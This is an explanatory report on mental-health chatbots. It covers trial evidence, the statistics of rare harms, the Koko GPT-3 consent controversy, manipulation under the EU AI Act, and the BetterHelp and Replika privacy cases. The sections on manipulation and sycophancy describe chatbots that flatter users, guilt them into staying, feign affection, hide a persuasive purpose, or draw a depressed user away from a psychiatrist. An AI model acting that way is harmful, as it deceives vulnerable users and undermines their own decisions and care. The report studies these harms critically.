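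Reviews that include older kinds of chatbot report larger effects on depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* reports an effect of 0.40 across ten studies, but almost no effect on anxiety (0.03, from eight studies with 1,161 people). *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which covers adolescents and young adults, reports a pooled effect on depression of 0.43. When that review analysed the two types of chatbot separately, the rule-based ones had a significant effect, but the generative ones did not because their results varied so widely. The trials also differed in many other ways, so this does not show that rule-based chatbots work better. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, note that few studies have compared the two directly.

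The measured effects vary partly because of what the comparison group received. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* reviews trials with university students. Compared with little or no intervention, chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.44. They had no reliable effect compared with another conversational program, though this estimate came from only two comparisons and was very imprecise. Together with the Limbic result, this suggests that CBT exercises and attention help somewhat in almost any format. It is much less clear that an LLM adds to the benefit, even if it keeps people coming back.

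### Trials on sleep and smoking

Two of the randomised trials of generative chatbots also measured sleep, and neither found that the chatbot improved it more than the comparison did. In the Limbic trial, participants could choose a course on sleep problems, and sleep scores improved equally with the app and the workbook. The other trial gave 400 pregnant women and new parents from minority groups either a maternal-health chatbot or a monthly children's book. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports no difference in sleep duration after 12 months. Anxiety scores differed by 0.10 points and depression scores by 0.23, and chance could easily explain both differences.

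According to a registry entry on Syfrah that seems to cover the same trial, the chatbot was Rosie, an app that answers questions about maternal and infant health. Rosie was not a course of therapy, so its failure to improve mood is not very surprising. People who used the chatbot more slept longer but were also more anxious. Anxiety may have led them to ask more questions, or the answers may have made them more anxious, but the data are not enough to tell which.

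Research on LLM chatbots for smoking is at an earlier stage. In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, Abroms, Wysota and colleagues (2025) gave 23 smokers a ChatGPT-based adviser alongside a text-message programme for four weeks, to test whether people would use it and whether it followed its instructions. The study had no comparison group. *Chatting your way to quitting* reports that 18.6% of smokers who used another chatbot stayed off cigarettes continuously, but that study had no comparison group either. Smokers who volunteer for such a study already want to quit, and some would have done so without the chatbot, so the figure doesn't show whether the chatbot helped.

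Larger trials are possible. *Artificial Intelligence in Health Promotion and Disease Reduction* lists a 2019 trial that randomised 57,214 smokers to versions of a quit-smoking app with and without a chatbot. The trial predates LLM products, but an app company can recruit and randomise its users just as cheaply today.

### Harms too rare to see

Researchers know much more about which harms chatbots could cause than about how often those harms occur. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review in npj Digital Medicine that catalogued 22 types of harm from LLM chatbots across 119 papers. The reviewers acknowledged that the rates of false statements, bias and flattery, and their effects on users, remain unclear.

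The trials cannot fill this gap, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose each user has a probability p of coming to some serious harm during a trial. The chance that none of n users does so is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The same rule applies to test conversations, but here n counts users instead of conversations.

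| Chatbot users, none seriously harmed | Highest rate still compatible | Harmed per million users at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 106 (as in the Therabot trial) | 2.8% | 28,000 |
| 322 (as in the Limbic trial) | 0.93% | 9,300 |
| 764 (the Therabot, Limbic and student chatbot groups together) | 0.39% | 3,900 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. McFadyen and colleagues found no serious events. Limbic users rated 1,222 conversations and marked one as harmful, but a therapist who reviewed it judged the chatbot's behaviour benign. In the student trial, ReachMD reports brief increases in distress in 4 of 336 chatbot users and 5 of 331 people in group therapy, and nothing serious. However, all of these results are consistent with a company's chatbot injuring several thousand people if it had a million users.

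The evidence for safety is weaker than the table suggests. The Limbic trial excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm, and Therabot's staff may have prevented harms that the researchers would otherwise have counted. Ordinary use has no such screening or supervision.

The 3/n rule also doesn't separate harm caused by the chatbot from harm that would have happened anyway. Some depressed people attempt suicide whatever app they use, so researchers need to show that the rate is higher with the chatbot than without it. Suppose 10 in 10,000 people would come to serious harm without the chatbot and 15 in 10,000 with it. A trial would need about 78,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. A trial of 210 people is too small to detect such an increase, and it could not show that a chatbot had prevented suicides either.

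### Whether to release these chatbots more widely now

The main argument for wider release is that so few people get any treatment. Jacobson told Dartmouth that there are 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider in the United States, and almost 75% of the Therabot group were receiving no medication or other therapy. *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* (Parks et al., 2025) argues that withholding digital products may carry more risk than offering them, and quotes a patient for whom the alternative to a chatbot was no care at all. All six authors worked for Unmind, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Nova, and five held share options in the company. The paper also argues that makers should have to prove systematically that their products are safe.

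The weak point in this case is that untreated people could be offered something other than a chatbot. In the Limbic trial, symptoms improved as much with a workbook, which cannot produce a dangerous reply that nobody has read. If the aim is to reach millions of untreated people cheaply, a workbook is the obvious thing to try first. The trial had no untreated group, so people may have recovered without much help from either product, but that would hardly strengthen the case for the chatbot.

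Jacobson argues more convincingly that people are already using LLMs for therapy without any oversight. A purpose-built chatbot with a crisis pathway and supporting staff is probably safer for someone who would otherwise confide in a general-purpose one, though no trial has shown this directly. Restricting Therabot to research until a trial of 150,000 people has results, while its least careful competitors stay on sale, would be perverse.

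The evidence supports offering a chatbot like Therabot to more adults with mild or moderate symptoms if staff supervise its use, but the same trial does not justify selling an unsupervised version. The FDA's advisers have asked for comparators stronger than a waiting list, and a gradual release could provide one if the company randomly assigned some new users to a workbook instead. As the number of users grew, the release could also reduce uncertainty about rare harms, but the company would have to follow up people who stop replying, since someone who has come to serious harm is unlikely to fill in the next questionnaire.

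## The Koko experiment: consent, disclosure and persuasion

People who joined the Therabot trial knew they were testing a chatbot. In October 2022, Koko, a US nonprofit that runs an online peer-support service, tested an LLM on about 4,000 people who had come for help from other users. Its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced the results on Twitter on 6 January 2023. Many people who replied accused Koko of experimenting on vulnerable people without their consent, but Morris said this was a misunderstanding.

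### Who knew what

People in distress wrote to the Koko bot, an automated account on the chat platform Discord. It asked a few questions, such as "What's the darkest thought you have about this?", and passed the problem on anonymously to another user, who sent back a short message. During the experiment, these volunteers could ask OpenAI's GPT-3 model to draft the reply, as Edwards explains in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*. They could edit the draft, send it unchanged or reject it, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. Koko ended the experiment after a few days and about 30,000 AI-assisted messages.

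Morris tweeted that users had rated the assisted messages significantly higher than those that volunteers wrote alone (p < .001), and that response times had halved to "well under a minute". Morris then wrote, "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work." Critics took this to mean that Koko had told its users only afterwards. Morris told Gizmodo that "people" meant the Koko team, and that users had known throughout because Koko told them when they signed up and labelled each assisted message "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

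That note explained very little, even if every message carried it. Users already knew the Koko bot as the account that asked questions and forwarded their problem, and nothing in its name suggested that a language model had written the sympathetic messages. Koko's welcome text also promised "real people who truly get you". A user could easily have read both the note and the welcome text and still believed that a stranger had written the message.

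The ratings are hard to interpret too. A p-value shows only that a difference is unlikely to be chance, and Koko's public reply to critics, *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023), gives no scores that would show its size. Volunteers chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts for the easier problems. If Morris's later account is right, the messages that users rated highly had the note on them, so the ratings give little reason to think that disclosure spoils the effect. The faster replies also raise a doubt about supervision, since a volunteer who answers in well under a minute has little time to check a draft.

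In the same reply, Morris compared the drafts to the ready-made birthday greetings that social networks offer. But the drafts were replies to people who had just described their darkest thoughts. Koko could have studied the question more openly. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* mentions research on AI help for peer supporters that Tim Althoff's group published that same January in a scientific journal, where others could check it.

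### Whether US research rules applied

Congress ordered oversight of research on people in 1974, after the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. Universities and others with federal funding must now submit such studies to an institutional review board (IRB), a research ethics committee. In general, private companies and nonprofits do not have to do this unless they take federal money or seek FDA approval, according to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023). Morris said that Koko had received no federal funding. Edwards and Gizmodo initially reported that experiments without consent were illegal, and both had to publish corrections.

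Morris argued instead that the experiment "would be exempt" from consent requirements because Koko did not plan to publish the results. That argument is weak because the federal rules, where they apply, cover investigations designed to produce general knowledge, whether or not the results appear in a journal. Morris had also just announced the findings on Twitter. Koko probably broke no research law, but only because of its funding and the kind of product it sold.

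The risks to people who wrote to Koko did not depend on who paid for the test. John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, told Gizmodo that anyone using technology outside standard care should "overly disclose" what they are doing. Like Koko, many US chatbot companies can legally try two versions of a chatbot on distressed users without outside review, so they largely decide what users are told about the test.

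### What a user needs to know

Consent to a chatbot's help is informed only if the user understands a few basic facts. An app for cutting down on drinking could state them in about a hundred words, as in this invented example.

| What the user needs to know | What the app might say |
|---|---|
| Whether it is a machine | "Software writes these replies. No person checks them first." |
| What it is for | "It helps people drink less. It cannot diagnose addiction or manage withdrawal." |
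| What evidence supports it | "In a trial of 300 adults, people using last year's version cut down by two drinks a week more than people given a leaflet." |
| Who reads the messages | "Our staff read a sample of conversations to look for mistakes." |
| What happens in a crisis | "If you mention suicide, you will see a helpline number. Nobody here is watching live." |
| Whether it may change | "We will tell you before we change how it replies." |

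The first line matters partly because people say more to a chatbot they take for a person. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment that found this. A company that is vague about whether users are talking to a chatbot therefore collects disclosures some of them would have withheld. One young person interviewed for *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts* compared a supportive message that turns out to be from an AI to a cardboard "cutout" standing in for a person.

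Disclosing AI use may also reduce trust less than Koko's team feared. In one experiment in *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, messages labelled as AI-assisted earned about as much trust as messages labelled as written without AI. The readers were not in distress, though, so a support service would need to check this with its own users.

People seem to notice statements about a chatbot's limits. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, randomised 768 students to four descriptions of an imaginary university chatbot. Students who read that it could not replace professional care were much more aware of its limits (d = 0.96), though this partly tests whether they had read the sentence, and nobody used a chatbot. A privacy promise increased students' sense of protection almost as much (d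 = 0.91). Since no real system existed to keep that promise, a false one would presumably have had the same effect.

Users also want to know in advance what a chatbot will do in an emergency. In *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists*, people with experience of eating disorders wanted the chatbot to say at the start that it would alert services such as their doctor if it detected a risk. Psychologists wanted it to say at the start that it was not a crisis service.

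The line about changes is the easiest to forget. NEDA's visitors could not have known that Tessa had gained a generative feature. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion chatbot. After an update made its replies more distant, the user felt rejected and grieved, despite knowing that it was not human. Consent given on the first day does not cover a product that behaves differently a year later, so a company should ask again before any major change.

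### Terms of service, minors and people in distress

Companies usually put such information in their terms of service, which few people read. Clicking "I agree" may form a contract, but it doesn't show that the person understood the terms. Someone who wants help tonight must also accept research and data sharing with the same click. (Consent to data processing has its own legal tests.) Malwarebytes' *"Just awful" experiment points suicidal teens at chatbot* (2023) reports that at-risk young people joined another Koko study by accepting the privacy policy and terms. Morris replied that IRBs sometimes exempt researchers from obtaining consent because asking would be impractical or even unethical. That is true, and a long form could well drive a suicidal teenager away. But in those cases an independent committee makes the decision, rather than the researcher who wants the data.

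Research with minors normally needs a parent's consent as well as the child's own agreement, known as assent. *Assessing Mood With the Identifying Depression Early in Adolescence Chatbot (IDEABot)* describes how a Brazilian team obtained both. The team told participants that nobody would listen to their recordings immediately and that the chatbot was not a way to get help, and gave them a psychiatrist's phone number. Requiring a parent's consent would be harder for a commercial app, because most of the young chatbot users RAND surveyed had told nobody about their use, and a teenager may be seeking advice about a parent. A sensible compromise is to let teenagers see general information and helplines without permission, and to require a parent's consent for a lasting coaching relationship or an experiment.

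Someone in acute distress may be unable to weigh six facts at once. They need to know immediately that no person is reading their messages and where to find one. The other four facts can wait until they are calmer. The company should not treat a click made in that state as consent to research.

### When influence becomes manipulation

Even fully informed users come to a behaviour-change chatbot to be influenced, so the ethical question is how it influences them. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, notes that definitions of manipulation vary between medicine, politics and law, but finds that they all involve deception or trickery. Philosophers also ask whether the influence gives people reasons they can assess or exploits a weakness such as guilt or fear. Another test is whether it serves a goal that the person would endorse on reflection.

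These tests can give different answers. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. It used facts and evidence, which looks like honest persuasion, but it was also instructed to hide its purpose. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100, but by only 6.3 when people read the chatbot's instructions beforehand. About half the effect therefore depended on people not knowing what the chatbot was doing.

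Someone who installs a drinking app already knows that it is meant to change their drinking, so disclosing that aim adds little. The company should disclose that it also designed the app to keep subscribers, because users may not know this.

A reminder that the user has scheduled, such as "It's Friday, and you planned to stop at two", passes all the tests because it is open, includes a reason and serves the user's own goal. Streaks, which count consecutive days of success, are less clear. They work mainly because people are reluctant to lose the count, but many people knowingly use that reluctance to control themselves. A streak serves the user if it counts days under the limit, but mostly serves the company if it counts days on which the user opened the app. Even a streak that serves the user can do harm if someone who breaks it after 40 days decides that the whole effort has failed.

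Flattery changes what people believe about themselves without giving them any evidence. Simulated affection is harder to judge, because a user who knows that the chatbot is software is not straightforwardly deceived. "That sounds like a hard week" is ordinary counselling language, but "I missed you" is false and is probably there to bring the user back.

Discouraging someone from leaving usually fails every test. A chatbot that answers "goodbye" with "Are you leaving me already?" uses guilt to obstruct a decision the user has made. But a chatbot may reasonably ask someone who has just mentioned suicide to stay while it shows a helpline number, since the purpose is plain and the user can still close the app.

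### Sycophancy and dependence

LLMs often flatter users even when nobody planned it. Researchers call this sycophancy, which a military psychiatrist described to the FDA's advisers as agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship than people who used a franker one. The sycophantic model's replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Yet people trusted that model more, rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again. A company that judges its chatbot by user ratings, as Koko did, could therefore make it worse without noticing.

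Tappin objects in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial* that whether a chatbot does harm depends on what the user would have done otherwise. This is fair, since a loyal friend might have taken the user's side too. The experiments do not show that people would be better off without a chatbot, but they make the right comparison for a company deciding how its own chatbot should answer.

The evidence on emotional dependence is more mixed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant overall effect on loneliness, relationships or social health. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Students who texted a randomly chosen peer became less lonely, while those who talked to a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote a daily one-sentence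 journal entry.

Longer and heavier use appears to be linked to worse outcomes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with other people. The study corrected statistically for the many who dropped out, but it did not assign use at random, and people whose friendships were already failing may have turned to the chatbot more. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* reports a similar pattern in two studies of ChatGPT, with less loneliness overall but more dependence and less socialising, especially among the heaviest users.

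An average effect near zero can hide a small group who are badly affected. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, quotes one user who gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another who had a panic attack on finding the site down. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad to be confiding in an AI because there seemed to be no one else. These accounts describe signs of dependence that a company should look for, although they cannot establish how common such dependence is.

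It should be easier to design a purpose-built therapy chatbot to avoid dependence than a companion chatbot, because therapy is supposed to end. If the drinking app works, the user eventually stops needing it. Its maker could set a date to review progress, suggest people the user might talk to, and treat rising use late in a programme as a warning, but few subscription businesses have a commercial reason to do this. In the Limbic trial, the extra time people spent with the chatbot brought no extra improvement, which is a reason to be cautious about treating heavier use as a benefit.

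### Reminders that "this is an AI"

Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring chatbots to identify themselves. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of systems that interact directly with people to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Some US states also require repeated reminders.

Such a label seems to do little to make people more cautious. A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw a prominent AI label but not the chatbot's instructions. Their support for the policy rose by 13.1 points, practically the same as with no label. Afterwards, 97.8% of them recalled the label, but at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI anyway. The conversations were short and about policy, so they provide little evidence about a user's attachment after six months.

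Repeatedly reminding people that they are talking to a chatbot might even hurt some of them. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that many people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them, so reminders won't necessarily weaken their attachment. For someone isolated, a reminder could deepen loneliness. No trial has established this, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

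Chatbots should still be labelled, because people have a right to know what they are talking to, whether or not it changes their behaviour. The label matters most when the answer is not obvious, as with Koko, whose users expected a person. Yet Article 50's rule for chatbots might not have helped them, because a volunteer stood between them and GPT-3 and they were arguably not interacting with it directly. A clear statement at the start, repeated when a user seems confused, is better justified than a banner every few hours. Statements about the chatbot's limits and its maker's aims probably do more good.

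### The EU ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act goes beyond disclosure and bans some kinds of influence outright. A chatbot breaks the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) only if several conditions hold together:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
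- The person therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

If a coaching app falsely tells a subscriber that most people relapse within a week of cancelling, and the subscriber pays for another month, the claim is deceptive and changes a decision. But a month's fee is not significant harm, so consumer law is the better remedy. If a chatbot persuades someone with severe depression that only it understands them, and they stop seeing their psychiatrist, all the conditions could be met.

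Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not deception. Long-term depression may count as a disability, while a bad month after a divorce probably would not. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Commission's guidelines mention chatbots that ostensibly offer mental-health support but exploit vulnerable users.

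These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and fines since 2 August 2025, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The July 2026 amendments added two bans to Article 5 without weakening anything already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. In its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the European Commission expects providers of general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation, but it also tells authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

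Krook doubts that the Act will stop a chatbot from harming someone by reinforcing their low mood over months of seemingly insignificant conversations. The Act covers harm that accumulates, but an authority would have to connect hundreds of individually harmless replies to a distorted decision and then to a serious injury. That will be difficult without the full transcripts and some record of how the company designed the chatbot.

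Medical treatment has more protection. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, states that the bans should not affect lawful medical practices, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, if they follow the applicable law and medical standards, including explicit consent. A therapist may deliberately provoke anxiety to treat a phobia, and a chatbot that lawfully delivers the same treatment should not break Article 5 by doing so. The protection is much less certain for a wellness app whose maker says it treats no disease. Such an app can still stay outside Article 5 by being open about its methods and avoiding serious harm, but if accused of manipulation, its maker could hardly then claim that the app was treatment.

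## BetterHelp and Replika: what happens to what users disclose

Someone who agrees to be helped by a chatbot has not agreed to everything its maker may later do with the conversation. In 2023, regulators in the United States and Italy took action over how companies handle what users tell them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that had passed its clients' health information to advertisers. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, blocked the companion chatbot Replika and later fined its maker, Luka, €5 million. BetterHelp's therapists are human, but a chatbot company that asked the same questions and made the same promises would face the same charges.

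### What BetterHelp promised and what it shared

People who wanted counselling from BetterHelp first had to fill in a questionnaire that asked about depression, suicidal thoughts and medication. As they did so, the company told them their answers would "stay private between you and your counselor", according to the FTC's *BetterHelp, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2023). On its services for Christians, LGBTQ people and teenagers, it also promised never to share users' email addresses with anyone.

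BetterHelp then gave email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo. It uploaded more than 7 million email addresses to Facebook, which matched about 4 million of them to accounts, according to TechRadar's *BetterHelp banned from sharing customer data with advertisers, social media giants*. BetterHelp also told Facebook which people had been in therapy before, so that Facebook could show advertisements to others like them. The FTC said that this brought in tens of thousands of paying users, and that BetterHelp set no limits on how Facebook and the other companies used the information.

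VPNOverview reported that BetterHelp called this an "industry-standard practice" and denied sharing names or anything said in therapy sessions. But an email address on a counselling service's list reveals that its owner has looked for counselling, and Facebook already has the names of most of its users. BetterHelp had also displayed a seal suggesting that it complied with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, although no agency or outside body had verified this.

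The FTC finalised its order against BetterHelp in July 2023. The company had to pay $7.8 million in partial refunds to people who had paid for counselling between August 2017 and December 2020. It may no longer share health data for advertising, and it needs a person's express consent before sharing personal information with most outside companies for other purposes. It also had to ask companies that had received users' data to delete it. An independent assessor will check its privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

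The $7.8 million payment was small. BetterHelp charged between $60 and $90 a week, so about 2,000 clients would pay that much in a year, and the advertising had brought in many times that number of clients. The ban probably matters more, because each later violation could cost BetterHelp up to $50,120. BetterHelp settled, so no court ruled on the charges.

### Why HIPAA usually misses chatbots

HIPAA protects health information only when it is held by health insurers, clearing houses that process medical bills, care providers who bill or make similar transactions electronically, or contractors that handle patient data for them. Fortune (2023) noted in its report on BetterHelp that companies that don't count as health-care providers fall outside the law. A chatbot company that charges its users' credit cards usually falls outside it too.

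If a patient types "I drank again last night" into an app provided by a hospital, HIPAA protects the message and binds the app's maker as the hospital's contractor. HIPAA does not apply if the same person downloads the same app from an app store. A consumer app can still adopt HIPAA's security measures, but users cannot easily tell a real safeguard from a seal like BetterHelp's.

The FTC Act fills part of this gap by banning unfair or deceptive business practices. Six of the FTC's eight charges against BetterHelp concerned false promises or facts it had failed to disclose. The other two alleged that it was unfair to use and disclose health information without express consent, and unfair to handle it without reasonable protection. A company that makes no promises about privacy can therefore still face charges. However, users cannot sue under the Act, and it generally does not cover genuine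 nonprofits such as NEDA or Koko.

The Health Breach Notification Rule requires some companies outside HIPAA to tell users and the FTC when health records have been disclosed without permission. The FTC used it against GoodRx, a prescription-discount company, in February 2023 but not against BetterHelp a month later. In a statement published with the FTC's analysis, FTC commissioner Christine Wilson explained that the rule covered records that "can be drawn from multiple sources", and BetterHelp's information came only from the client. On this reading, the rule does not cover an app that receives only typed messages but may cover one that also imports sleep data from a watch.

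The FTC rewrote the rule in 2024 to clarify that it covers health apps. According to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*, the FTC has since rescinded a Biden-era policy that required such apps to warn users of breaches. The headline uses the word "rule", but the description fits a 2021 policy statement that Wilson had opposed. If the FTC rescinded only that statement, the rule itself still stands, although the FTC seems less eager to interpret it broadly.

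Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, comes closest to a general law on consumer health data. It protects information about a person's physical or mental health, including what a company infers from other data. A company needs consent to collect more than the service requires, separate consent to share it, and a signed authorisation to sell it. The act also covers nonprofits, and users can sue under it. Utah goes further on one point by banning mental-health chatbot companies from selling what users tell them. Users in states without such a law depend mainly on the FTC.

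### The block and the fine against Replika

The San Francisco company Luka presented its chatbot Replika as a way to improve mood, learn to cope with stress and calm anxiety. Users could set it up as a friend, a romantic partner, a mentor or a therapist. On 2 February 2023, after press reports and some checks of its own, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and Luka cut off access there. In June, the Garante agreed to suspend the order if Luka met six conditions, including adding an age check and showing Italian users an updated privacy policy before they signed up.

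In its final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the Garante judged how Replika operated on the day of the block under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Luka did not reply to the formal charges.

| What the Garante found on 2 February 2023 | GDPR articles breached | What was still wrong in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Luka had not matched each use of data to a legal basis, and had named none for training its model | 5(1)(a) and 6 | Nothing that needed a further order, since a revised policy listed the bases |
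| The privacy policy was only in English, gave no storage periods, did not say the service was for adults only, and misled users about transfers to the US and automated decisions | 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 | It was still only in English, still gave no storage periods and could still mislead users about transfers |
| There was no age check, and children who gave their age could carry on chatting | 5(1)(c), 24 and 25(1) | Users could change their date of birth after signing up, and could avoid a 24-hour lockout by browsing privately |

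The Garante dropped a further charge about children's consent because Luka did not offer Replika to children and so, it reasoned, needed no legal basis for processing their data. It upheld another charge because Luka, despite formally excluding children, had done nothing to stop them from using Replika.

The published decision omits the amount of the fine, but the Garante's press release, *AI*, puts it at €5 million. Luka also had 30 days to correct its privacy policy and age checks. It has appealed, and the Garante's website still described the appeal as pending in May 2026.

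Luka may argue that the Garante had no power to fine it. Under the GDPR, a company with an EU base answers mainly to the authority of the country where that base is, and Luka told the Garante that it had staff in the Netherlands. But Luka never gave the name or address of a Dutch company, or any document proving that one existed, so the Garante went ahead with the case.

OpenAI won on a similar point in March 2026, when the Court of Rome annulled the Garante's €15 million fine over ChatGPT. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that Ireland's regulator had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish company about nine months before the fine. The court held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland by then, and it did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the rules. Luka's case looks much weaker unless it can prove that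 its Dutch office was real.

### When an ordinary chat becomes health data

Replika's users discussed their moods and anxieties with the chatbot, but the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined its developer, Luka, without deciding whether the company had handled health data lawfully. The Garante's 2023 order blocking Replika cited Article 9 of the GDPR, which protects health data, but the formal charges a year later did not.

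A company that processes personal data in the EU needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6, which include the person's consent, the need to perform a contract, and the company's legitimate interests. If the data concern health, the company also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, which don't include an ordinary contract with the user or legitimate interests. One exception covers health care, but it requires a professional bound by secrecy. Most chatbot companies have nobody in that role, so in practice they need the user's explicit consent.

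Luka told the Garante that it already had users' explicit consent because they shared sensitive information spontaneously. This argument is poor because someone who writes about a panic attack presumably wants a reply, but has not agreed to whatever else the company may do with the message. Consent under the GDPR must be informed and specific, and Luka's privacy policy at the time did not mention training its model.

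A drinking app could ask for consent with two unticked boxes, so that users can agree to one use of their data without the other. The first might read, "Use what I say about my drinking to write replies to me," and the second, "Use it to improve the software as well." Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, so a company that obtains consent with a tick cannot demand a letter to cancel it. Withdrawal does not make past use unlawful, but the company must stop using the data and will usually have to delete it.

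If the company will process health data on a large scale, it must also assess the risks in writing before it starts. The assessment should describe what will happen to the data, why this is necessary, what could go wrong for users and how the company will prevent it. Luka gave the Garante an assessment that was neither dated nor signed, so Luka could not use it to prove that the work was done before the block. The assessment gave legitimate interests as the legal basis for training, but did not explain why Luka needed the data or weigh Luka's interests against those of users.

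Health data need not mention a diagnosis. "I drank again last night", sent to an app for people who want to stop drinking, suggests a relapse. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 9 of the GDPR covers sensitive facts that others can deduce from ordinary ones. It held in 2024 that an online order for medicine sold only in pharmacies can be health data even when no prescription is needed. A chatbot maker should therefore treat the whole conversation as health data rather than sort it sentence by sentence. The times of the messages may need the same care, since someone who writes at four every morning is probably not sleeping well. The UK kept nearly identical rules when it left the EU.

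### Where one message goes

The GDPR divides responsibility between controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle data on a controller's instructions. Several companies may receive a message that the user of the drinking app types into a single chat window.

| Where "I drank again last night" goes | What happens to it | Who is responsible under the GDPR |
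|---|---|---|
| The app maker | It stores the message with the user's account and sends it on for a reply | The app maker, as controller |
| The foundation-model supplier | Its LLM composes the reply, and it may keep a copy for a time to check for misuse | The app maker as controller, with the supplier as processor; the supplier becomes a controller if it uses the message for purposes of its own |
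| An analytics or advertising firm | It learns that this device opened the app and perhaps which button the user pressed | The app maker for sending the data, and the firm as well if it uses them for itself |
| A training dataset | Someone selects the message, removes names and uses it to adjust a model | Whichever company decided to train on it |

The app maker's contract with the model supplier deserves the most attention, because users rarely know that the supplier exists. The contract should bar the supplier from training on the messages and require it to delete its copies quickly. If the supplier ignores these terms, it becomes responsible for what it does, but the app maker must still show that it chose the supplier carefully.

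An analytics firm can learn roughly what a user wrote without seeing the text, for example if the app reports an event called "relapse logged" along with the phone's advertising ID. BetterHelp did something similar, and an app maker could do it by accident if a programmer installs a standard measurement tool and keeps its default settings. US law has no general equivalent of the controller and processor roles, so each company answers mainly for its own promises and conduct.

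Luka's account of how it trained Replika shows why the last row is often in dispute. Luka collected users' reactions to replies, such as "love" or "meaningless", their ratings of conversations, and short snippets of chat for context. It said it removed names, addresses and phone numbers, shuffled the snippets and used them to adjust its LLM. On this basis, it told the Garante that it used no personal data for training.

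This would be right only if nobody could reasonably trace a snippet to a person. "I drank again last night, and the custody hearing is on Tuesday" contains no name, but a former spouse would recognise it. Shuffling does not help if the revealing details are in the same snippet. In 2025 the Garante opened a separate investigation into the training and asked Luka what data it used and whether it had anonymised them.

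### What stays in a model after deletion

A company can delete a message from a database by finding the right row, but it can't remove the message from an LLM this way because training spreads the influence of each example across billions of numbers. Most examples leave no recoverable trace, but models sometimes memorise unusual or repeated passages and reproduce them word for word. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A therapeutic chatbot trained on its users' conversations could in principle repeat one user's disclosure to another.

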